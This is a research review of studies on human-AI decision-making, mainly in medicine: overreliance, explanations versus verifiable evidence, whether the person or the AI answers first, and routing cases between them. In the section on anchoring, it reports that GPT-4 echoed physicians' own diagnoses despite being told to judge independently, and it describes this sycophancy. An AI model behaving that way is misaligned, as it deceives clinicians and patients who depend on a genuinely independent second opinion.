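A check must also expose mistakes. Suppose the analyst skims the rationale in 3 minutes but finds it so plausible that they notice only one error in ten. The average total is then 16.7 minutes, made up of 3 minutes of reading, 0.2 minutes of redoing and 13.5 minutes of repairs. Accepting the answers without reading the rationale would have taken less time.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account on 731 crowdworkers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. One form of explanation was a highlighted path, which crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong. The highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were slow to solve unaided, but not on the small and medium ones. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were laborious to follow and did not reduce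 overreliance. People also relied less on wrong answers when the bonus for each solved maze was 50 cents rather than 1 cent.

In one small test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer they know is wrong, but it may not help designers much, because a program that can detect a crossed wall could reject the answer without involving a person.

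### Persuasive rationales and checkable evidence

The main objection to showing people more is that a persuasive explanation also makes wrong answers more convincing, as Bansal and colleagues found. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time unaided, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose even though the explanation did not improve their accuracy, which remained far below the AI's accuracy of about 76%. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), neither of two kinds of explanation affected people's confidence in their decisions, although people were more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

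*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) replies that the objection applies to explanations of how an AI reached its answer, but not to evidence that lets people verify the answer. For example, if an AI says Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from one sentence. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader learns what influenced the AI but still has to read the rest of the review, which might say that the film was terrible.

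On this account, an explanation doesn't have to describe the AI's reasoning faithfully. A proof, for example, is useful if each step is valid, however the AI found it. Even a poor AI can help if people can easily check its answers. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels images with 80% accuracy and an AI that is right 10% of the time. If the person recognises every right AI answer and labels the rest alone, the two together are right 10% + (90% × 80%) = 82% of the time.

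Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementarity. Three of the other 24 also showed it, but the explanations may have contributed nothing in those three. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments when the results were already available, and the experiments differed in many other ways. A stronger test would randomly assign people doing the same task to see either a rationale or checkable evidence.

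In many tasks, people can't easily verify the AI's answer. A highlighted sentence can't establish whether a defendant will reoffend, because that also depends on events that haven't happened yet. Evidence may also verify only one kind of answer. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but finding that one path is invalid doesn't rule out others. Similarly, a linked clause can confirm what a contract says in one place, but a later clause might still change it.

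Defenders of explanations can also argue that they help when people can learn from feedback. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues re-examined, explanations were associated with better results when people were told which answers were right. But participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment received this feedback after every case, and adding explanations to confidence scores still did not significantly improve their results. Feedback alone is therefore not enough to make every explanation useful.

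### Evidence from professionals

Most of these experiments used crowdworkers or other online participants, who may lack the knowledge to spot a flaw in an explanation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 101 US radiologists for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked unaided. The others saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

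Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked unaided. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points with a diagnosis alone and by 2.5 points with a list of five diagnoses, but neither gain was significant. When the AI's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed that diagnosis at least 63% of the time, compared with about 30% for those who saw the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps doctors spot errors, while a list of five can seem complete and discourage them from considering other diagnoses.

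Other results from the trial make that explanation doubtful. The AI was right 80% of the time when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and 65% when it gave a list, counting only the first entry. The advantage of reasoning remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference. But it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although that comparison left out cases where the format could have mattered most.

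Radiologists who saw the reasoning also followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis with a faulty explanation (30.4% and 30.6%). They accepted right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) than when it didn't (90.8%). We would expect the opposite pattern from doctors who were checking the reasoning closely. The trial is therefore good evidence that radiologists did better with this form of advice than with none, but weak evidence that the explanation helped them catch errors. The benefit was augmentation rather than complementarity, because the AI alone outperformed every group.

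There is less evidence from professionals for the other devices. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a 2020 medical study in which confidence scores improved diagnosis compared with AI advice without them. The trials of prediction sets used online participants. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* (2026) compared such sets with the labels that several experts gave to cervical images. The sets reliably included the right class but often added unlikely ones, and the study did not test whether clinicians decide better with them. The radiologists' lists of five don't answer that question either, because every list had the same length, so its length could not show how uncertain the AI was.

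Clinical research without AI supports cognitive forcing, but Buçinca and colleagues tested it with AI only on crowdworkers. The strongest argument is for giving people evidence they can check, but the five favourable results that Fok and Weld found came from mazes, trivia and other question answering, not professional work.

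## The case for changing who judges first

Some researchers trace the failures of human-AI pairs to the order in which the two work. A doctor who reads the AI's diagnosis before thinking about the patient may never form a separate opinion, and then has nothing to compare with the AI's diagnosis when it is wrong. These researchers think the person and the AI should judge each case separately and then compare their answers.

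In the 100-case example, a person and an AI who answer separately agree on 65 cases and are right in 55 of those, or 85%. Agreement is therefore a useful signal even if the AI's confidence scores are uninformative, and the person can spend extra time on the 35 disagreements. Now suppose the person sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in 80% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The two now agree on 93 cases and are right in 71 of them, or 76%. That is barely above the AI's 75% accuracy, so agreement adds little evidence that an answer is right. Only 7 disagreements remain, so even a person who resolved every disagreement correctly would get 78 cases right instead of 90.

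Designers can choose whether the person or the AI answers first. In a second-opinion workflow, the person answers, sees the AI's answer, and then keeps or revises their own. In an AI-first workflow, the person starts from the AI's answer.

### Physicians with a chatbot and no set order

Interest in whether the person or the AI should judge first grew partly out of a disappointing trial. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference service UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4. Physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Graders marked their answers without knowing who had used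 the AI.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and the researchers estimated that it scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians working without it. That estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 2 to 30 points, because GPT-4 went through the six cases only three times. Still, physicians who copied its answers would probably have done much better than those who consulted it.

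Goh and colleagues suggested that the wording of the prompts could explain the gap. They had refined their own prompt over several rounds. They thought physicians might do better with training in writing prompts, or with prompts built into the software.

Similar access to GPT-4 helped more with treatment decisions. In the 2025 trial *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 physicians decided what to do next in five cases as new information arrived. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, compared with 35.7% for those without it and 43.7% for GPT-4 alone. The trial therefore showed augmentation without complementarity, because GPT-4 raised physicians' scores but physicians using it did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

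Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. After adjusting for time, the researchers still found a gain of 5.4 points, but they suspect that using the model also helped by making physicians pause. They propose a future trial in which one group pauses to reconsider without AI. Such a group would also be useful in trials of second-opinion workflows, since anyone who answers twice gets a second look at the case.

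Neither trial specified when physicians had to consult the model, so the results can't show whether a bad order of work held physicians back in the first trial or a good one helped them in the second.

### A trial that compared the two orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used the same six cases and scoring as the 2024 trial. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to act as a diagnostic partner, without retraining it.

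The 43 physicians in the second-opinion group first completed each case with their usual resources. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which produced its own analysis, with five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. The system then made a table showing whether each proposed diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, with brief comments on the evidence for and against it. The physicians could discuss the case with the system before keeping or changing their answers.

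The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case and saw the AI's analysis before giving any answers. They could also ask for the comparison table but didn't have to.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Usual resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's median was 89.5%, which is probably the source of the 90% in the paper's abstract. Both groups did significantly better than physicians with their usual resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. Physicians benefited mainly by producing fewer very poor answers.

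Everett and colleagues credit the collaborative design. Physicians without AI and GPT-4 alone each scored about the same as in the 2024 trial, so a better model can't explain why physicians now gained from using it. But no group in the new trial used ordinary ChatGPT, and the design wasn't the only change. The researchers report that 32% of participants in the earlier trial were using generative AI for the first time, compared with 8% in theirs. A member of the research team also showed everyone how to paste the whole case into the system. Physicians may have done better because the AI received all the facts, regardless of whether the physician or the AI judged first.

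### How much the order mattered

The trial had no separate group of physicians who worked without AI. The 75% is the second-opinion group's score before they saw the AI's analysis. They gained 7 points on their second attempt, but some of that gain might have come from the second look alone. The AI-first group's 10-point lead over the 75% is better evidence that the AI helped, because physicians were randomly assigned to the two groups.

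The 3-point difference between the two orders was not significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point difference, and the 95% interval runs from about 2 points in favour of the second opinion to nearly 8 in favour of AI-first. The results are consistent with a modest advantage for AI-first, but they give little support to the idea that physicians do much better when they judge first.

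The AI-first group did 8.9% better on the decisions that would most directly affect a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps. The difference was significant, but it was one of several secondary results and its interval is wide (1.1% to 16%), so it needs replicating. Still, it runs against the expectation that people decide better if they commit to an answer first. The result makes sense if the AI is usually the better judge, because physicians who stick to their own first answer would then do worse than those who start from the AI's.

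Second opinions also did some harm. After physicians saw the AI's analysis, their scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In the AI-first group, at least one physician read the output critically. The AI's analysis listed a fever for a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), and the physician pointed out that the case described no fever.

### Anchoring in both directions

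Anchoring is the tendency of a first number or opinion to pull later judgments towards it. A buyer who has seen a house listed at $500,000 will usually guess a higher value than one who saw the same house listed at $400,000. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974, and later researchers have found it among radiologists who saw an AI's reading before making their own. Training may not remove the AI's influence. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned worse when some of the AI's advice contained deliberate errors.

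A second-opinion workflow protects the person's first answer from this effect, but it can expose the AI to the same problem. A language model bases its reply on everything in the conversation, including any diagnosis the physician has typed in. Developers also train these models on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The resulting tendency to tell users what they want to hear is called sycophancy.

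Everett and colleagues had instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. When the transcripts suggested that it was not doing so, they compared 29 of its analyses from each group with physicians' first answers to the same cases. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 1 of the 29 analyses where it had not seen the physician's answers, and in 14 of the 29 where it had. For next steps, the figures were 7 and 15. This check was small and covered only two of the six cases, and the researchers ran it after they had noticed the pattern. But the difference in diagnoses is too large to be explained by chance, and it means that physicians were often reading their own opinion presented as an independent one.

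The damage can be worse when the AI follows the person than when the person follows the AI. In the 100-case example, suppose the AI receives the person's answer and repeats it in 80% of the cases where the two would have disagreed. The AI gains 12 right answers it would have missed but loses 16 it would have gotten right. Even a perfect chooser would then score 74, one point less than the AI alone.

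### What independence would require

The trial protected the physician's judgment in one group and the AI's in the other, but never both in the same case. Software could protect both. It would send the AI the facts of the case in a session that excludes the physician's conclusions, then hide the reply until the physician had recorded an answer. The software would then show both answers together, and a separate AI session could write the comparison. This design withholds the physician's conclusions from the model instead of telling the model to ignore them.

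The second-opinion arrangement takes longer because the physician has to work through every case in full. Among physicians who followed the trial's instructions, those in the second-opinion group took 723 seconds per case, compared with 631 in the AI-first group. The extra minute and a half would be easier to justify if it improved accuracy.

Outside an experiment, it's also hard to separate the facts from the physician's opinion of them. In the trials, the physician and the AI read the same finished description of the patient. In a clinic, somebody has to decide which questions to ask, which tests to order and what to write down. *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Kim, 2026) describes a tool that checks clinicians' notes at a clinic in Nairobi. If a clinician suspects malaria and asks only about fever and travel, a tool that reads only the notes will get a case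 that already looks like malaria. Keeping the two judgments separate also doesn't prevent correlated errors.

### When members of the public ask a chatbot

People who consult a chatbot about their own symptoms have even less of this structure. They decide what to tell it, usually without recording their own opinion first, and then what to take from its replies. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read a description of a medical problem, such as a sudden, severe headache during an evening out. They named the conditions that might explain it and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a fourth used whatever they would normally use at home,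 usually a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better at choosing what to do than the fourth group, which was not given a model, and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

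The transcripts show where the relevant conditions disappeared.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models did about 26 percentage points worse in conversation with users than when given the full description. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In 7 of the 16, the user added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which steered the model towards the user's theory, much as the physicians' answers had steered GPT-4. The models also made errors of their own. Two users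 described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

At least 34 more points were lost between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, so users did only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

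Separate judgments would address the first of these losses if the AI got all the facts. Patients don't know which symptoms matter, so the AI would have to ask about them, as a doctor does. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking. But the second loss occurred after the right answer had appeared on the screen, and changing the order of work would not have helped people recognise it.

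### Answering first in rheumatology

In two trials led from Marburg, Germany, people gave their own answers about rheumatic diseases, which affect the joints and often other organs, before consulting an AI. The two trials had very different results.

The earlier study, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), gave 68 medical students three written cases. Students who used ChatGPT-4o after giving a first answer ended with the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for the model alone. This is a case of complementarity. The published counts imply that students corrected the model 14 times and discarded its right answer 8 times.

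Nearly all of those corrections came from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Before they consulted ChatGPT, 73.5% of the students had diagnosed her correctly. The model was right only 17.6% of the time and usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. After seeing its answer, only 52.9% had the right diagnosis, and many had given up a correct answer they had already written down. Two students who received the wrong suggestion asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and then kept their original diagnosis. Answering first gave these two a reason to question the AI, but they still needed a fact that could settle the disagreement.

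The later trial tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. According to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, about a quarter of them rheumatologists, diagnosed three difficult cases taken from published reports. The control group could use any resource except language models, according to the trial's registry entry, Philipps University Marburg's *Evaluation of a Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model as a Diagnostic Copilot*.

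Physicians who used Prof. Valmed were right 33.3% of the time, about the same as the control group (35.0%). They took an average of 94 seconds per case, compared with 206 in the control group. The tool alone also scored 33.3%.

This trial also shows why a separate control group matters. Physicians in the Prof. Valmed group were right 22% of the time before they used it. They improved on their own first answers by 11 points, but did no better than colleagues who used other resources. Everett and colleagues relied on a comparison with physicians' own first answers for their second-opinion group. Those physicians had search engines and reference works for the first attempt, which makes a false gain less likely but doesn't rule one out.

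The physicians' confidence rose more than their accuracy. Their average confidence was 39% before they used Prof. Valmed and 57% afterwards, but they were then right only a third of the time. The researchers found substantial overreliance on the tool and little underreliance. As in the carbohydrate experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, having a first answer to compare with the AI's did not stop people from accepting its mistakes.

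The students and the physicians followed much the same sequence, so the sequence can't explain why only the students gained. The trials differed in their cases, their participants and their AI, which was right 71.6% of the time in one and 33.3% in the other. For the physicians, the demonstrated benefit of Prof. Valmed was speed. A hospital might reasonably want a tool that halves the time for the same accuracy, but the trial doesn't show that having physicians answer first protects against the tool's errors.

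## The case for dividing the work between person and machine

A person and an AI both still work on every case when designers show people more about the AI's answer or change who answers first. A third group of researchers would instead give each case to whichever of the two handles it better, so nobody would have to decide whom to believe when they disagree.

In the 100-case example, the person is right 70 times and the AI 75 times. Suppose that software can sort the cases into routine and unusual ones before anyone answers them, with these results:

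| | Cases | Person right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 42 | 54 |
| Unusual | 40 | 28 | 21 |

If the AI decides the routine cases and the person decides the unusual ones, they get 54 + 28 = 82 right. The stronger team in the earlier example got 79 right, and its human member had to judge all 100 cases. At six minutes a case, dividing the cases also cuts the person's time from ten hours to four. This division works only if the person is better than the AI at some kind of case that the software can recognise in advance.

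### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Much of the evidence for this view comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability of various abnormalities. Each X-ray came alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on 224,316 X-rays but had no access to any patient's history, so only the radiologists could use that contextual information.

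Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers compared each answer with the average judgment of five experienced chest radiologists. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those experts.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' own unaided estimates would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But radiologists who saw the predictions were no more accurate on average than those who didn't, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's.

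Clinical history did reduce the radiologists' average error, but only by 4%. The gain is also somewhat fragile, since it was not significant in three of six alternative analyses, one of which kept only the cases where the experts' verdict was clear.

The AI's average effect was close to zero because it helped radiologists on some X-rays and hindered them on others. Seeing its prediction made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but less accurate when it was unsure. The AI was rarely confident that an abnormality was present, so the experiment provides little evidence about those cases. Even when its confidence that an abnormality was absent helped radiologists, the AI alone did better than they did with its help.

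### Why extra information made readings worse

People who weigh evidence correctly can't do worse, on average, by learning more. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked for errors in how the radiologists combined the AI's prediction with their own reading, and found two. In two parts of the experiment, the same radiologist read the same X-ray with and without the AI, so the researchers could see how the prediction changed each estimate.

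Radiologists gave the AI too little weight. The strength of a piece of evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 4 means that the evidence is four times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent, and it multiplies the odds of disease by 4. The model that best fitted the radiologists' estimates was roughly

log(final odds) = 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds) + 0.26 × log(AI's likelihood ratio).

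If the AI's evidence were entirely separate from the radiologist's, both weights should be 1. With a weight of 0.26, evidence that should multiply the odds by 16 only about doubles them. This error wastes information but does no harm on its own, because the radiologist still adjusts in the right direction, just not far enough.

The other error was to treat the AI's prediction as separate evidence when the AI and the radiologist had read the same image. Suppose that one in five patients with certain symptoms has pneumonia, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds become 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. The AI examines the same image, finds the same shadow and also reports 50%. The AI has added no new evidence, so the right estimate is still 50%. A radiologist who counts the shadow again multiplies the odds by another 4 and gets 4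 to 1, or 80%.

The low weight radiologists give the AI would limit this error. With a weight of 0.26, the estimate rises from 50% to 59% instead of 80%. Training radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them that it had read the same image, could therefore make the error worse.

Double counting can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the radiologist puts the probability of pneumonia at 60% and the AI, reading the same image, puts it at 40%. The AI's lower estimate is a reason for doubt. But 40% is still above the starting rate of 20%, so someone who treats it as separate evidence will count it in favour of pneumonia. Under the model above, the estimate rises to about 65%. The radiologists' actual estimates also rose, on average, after they saw an AI prediction between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

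Agarwal and colleagues found that a model with both errors fitted the data much better than models in which radiologists allowed for the shared evidence. They did not preregister this part of the analysis, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the main comparison. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* examines the same error in theory and identifies conditions in which AI advice leaves people worse off than having no advice.

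### Choosing who decides each case

If assistance helps on some cases and harms on others, a hospital can choose among three options for each X-ray: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues choose the option with the lowest value of

*m* × *V* + *C*,

where *V* is the expected error given the AI's prediction, *m* is the cost in dollars of a missed diagnosis, and *C* is the cost of the radiologist's time. They count a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed diagnosis, based on the radiologists' own treatment recommendations. They set *C* at $10 for either option that involves a radiologist and at zero for the AI alone.

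The next table applies the rule to invented error rates, counting every error as a missed diagnosis that costs $1,000.

| | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident: errors per 100 cases | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| AI confident: cost per case | $20 | $70 | $50 |
| AI unsure: errors per 100 cases | 30 | 20 | 24 |
| AI unsure: cost per case | $300 | $210 | $250 |

The AI should decide the cases on which it is confident, and an unaided radiologist should decide the rest. In cases where the AI is unsure, the radiologist prevents 10 errors in every 100, so paying $10 a case is worthwhile only if an error costs more than $100. If radiologists used the AI well enough to make only 16 errors per 100 of these cases, assistance would cost $170 a case and become the best option.

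Agarwal and colleagues worked out how best to divide real cases between AI and radiologists when checking for airspace opacity, a clouding of the lung on an X-ray. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If the cost is high enough, the AI should decide about 49% of cases and radiologists the rest, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, this division would reduce errors and save about $4.90 a case in radiologists' time.

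If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly, the best division of work would be different. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, but radiologists who could see its prediction would decide the rest. The case for withholding the AI's prediction from radiologists therefore depends on errors they make in combining the evidence, which training might reduce. Agarwal and colleagues did not test such training, and they caution that their conclusion may not apply to generative AI, which can do more than supply a probability.

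### Learning when to pass a case on

A routing rule needs an estimate of how well each option will do on a new case. Agarwal and colleagues had readings of the same patients under each option. For each option, they calculated the average error for each patient and fitted a smooth curve of that error against the AI's predicted probability. For a new X-ray, the rule needs only the AI's probability and the three curves.

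Computer scientists have developed methods that use the whole case instead of a single probability. They call this learning to defer. Developers collect past cases with both the right answer and a person's answer, and train a model to answer cases itself or pass them on. In a method that Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020, passing the case on is simply one more answer. A model that sorts photographs into ten categories would have eleven options. During training, it gets credit for the eleventh only when the person labelled that photograph correctly. The model should then pass on a case when

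probability that the person is right > probability that the AI's best answer is right.

If a person's time costs money, the gap must also be large enough to cover that cost. Training the model jointly to answer and to defer also allows the training to focus on the cases the model will keep and give little weight to those that people handle well.

Routing also allows several people to work on the hardest cases. Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, in *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, simulated this with data from an experiment in which online workers sorted 100 images into ten categories, such as a breed of dog. The AI was right on 77 images. Compared with having one unaided person label each image, letting the AI label everything raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, giving every person the AI's advice raised it by 11.7 points, and routing raised it by 19.5 points.

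When the rule could use an average of one human judgment per image, it gave 64 images to the AI alone and 16 to one person with the AI's advice. It gave each of the 20 hardest to a group of four or five unaided people. Fügener and colleagues' estimates show why those groups should not see the AI's advice. On an image where the AI is 40% certain of its answer, one unaided person would be right about 56% of the time and a group of five about 74%. With the AI's advice, both would be right about 54% of the time, because adding people helps little when all of them have read the same wrong suggestion.

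The benefit of routing disappeared when people and the AI had trouble with the same images. In that version of the simulation, routing gained 9.1 points and letting the AI label everything gained 9.4. In a version where people did well on the images that were hard for the AI, routing gained 24.0 points. No one in the original experiment worked under a routing rule, so the simulation can't show whether people would behave differently if they knew they were getting the hard images.

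### Routing in a fact-checking experiment

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested routing rules with online participants, who judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, had no web access. In the first round, 1,501 people saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers used the results to predict how other arrangements would perform, then tested five arrangements on new participants.

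| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide without AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide and always see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest unaided | 74.8% |
| AI decides when confident, people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% |

The first figure and the last two are predictions from the first round. In the second round, all five arrangements came within 1.6 percentage points of their predicted accuracy. The last two arrangements did not differ significantly in accuracy, so once the AI had handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its probability for the others made almost no difference.

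Routing helped because people overruled the AI too often when it was confident. They would have done better by following it whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%. When it put the chance at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, while following the AI would have been no better than tossing a coin. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it rated 50%.

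The AI's uncertain predictions made the radiologists less accurate, but not the fact-checkers. Double counting may explain the difference. The radiologists and their AI had read the same image, whereas the fact-checkers could look up information that GPT-4o could not. Estimates from unaided people and from GPT-4o were only weakly correlated, so there was less shared evidence to count twice. The fact-checkers' main error was overconfidence in their own findings. Of the statements they rated definitely false, 29% were true.

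Routing gained less than two points over letting GPT-4o decide everything. The researchers estimate that the gain would be negligible with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest trial of routing in medicine is MASAI, which tested AI in Swedish breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, so the AI never decided a case alone.

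Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women and excluded 19 of them from the analysis. They report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
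| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening did not increase their rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening therefore met the trial's standard, known as non-inferiority, but was not shown to reduce interval cancers. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is accurate as a count (82 compared with 93) but suggests a firmer result than the trial produced.

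The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant and came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had 29% more of these and only 11 fewer interval cancers. The trial doesn't show how many of the additional cancers would have harmed the women who had them. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

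AI-supported screening also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If standard screening always takes two readings, then with AI about 88 of every 100 mammograms had one reader and 12 had two. The lighter workload is a substantial benefit where breast radiologists are scarce, and Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method.

However, the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from routing, because the software also marked suspicious areas on the images for radiologists in the AI group. No group had only the routing or only the marks, and none tested the AI alone. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer*, a review of studies on a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement when radiologists had AI assistance. This hints that the marks were not responsible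 for the whole gain in MASAI, but the evidence is weak because the scans and software were different.

### When the routing rule goes wrong

Routing spares people from deciding when to trust the AI, but it needs a rule for that decision, usually one based on the AI's confidence. Calibration can correct confidence that is consistently too high or too low. In the fact-checking experiment, the researchers sorted GPT-4o's raw scores into 200 groups and replaced each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. But calibration can't help if the AI is just as confident when it's wrong as when it's right, which was the problem Xu and colleagues had with GPT-5-mini.

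A routing rule that worked when a hospital installed it can also fail later. Suppose that in the routing example a new scanner lowers the AI's accuracy on routine cases from 90% to 65%. The AI now gets 39 of the 60 routine cases right, and the total falls from 82 to 67, below the 70 that the person would have scored alone. No one notices the drop because radiologists don't read the routine cases. A hospital could guard against this by sending radiologists a random sample of those cases, though this would use up some of the time that routing saved.

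Routing also changes the mix of cases that people see. Imagine that 20 of every 100 patients have a disease and the AI clears 60 patients, only one of whom has it. Of the 40 who reach the radiologist, 19 have the disease, which is nearly half. A radiologist who still expects one in five will miss too many. The researchers in the fact-checking experiment addressed this by telling unaided participants what share of the statements they received were true. They point out that earlier routing methods did not account for how people's beliefs and effort change in response to the routing rule.

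### Predicting who benefits from assistance

Some routing rules can send a case to a person who sees the AI's advice, but the value of that advice varies from person to person. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, re-examined data on 140 of the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment. The effect of AI assistance ranged from raising a radiologist's average error by about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale to lowering it by about 1.4. These differences are large, since the radiologists' average errors without AI ranged from only about 6 to 14 points.

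Years of experience, specialising in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict which radiologists benefited from AI. Neither did accuracy without AI, when Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and the benefit of AI on another. Measuring both on the same patients would have made weaker radiologists appear to gain more, because someone who reads an X-ray badly by chance the first time will usually do better the second time, with or without help.

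The AI's own errors mattered more. Radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average when the AI's prediction was within 20 points of the right answer, but rose by 16.8 points in the rare cases when it was more than 80 points off.

Yu and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to test how each radiologist responds to AI assistance before deciding who should get it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later paper by Daniel Martin (2026) that may offer a shortcut. It found that radiologists with a more accurate view of their own ability gained more from AI.

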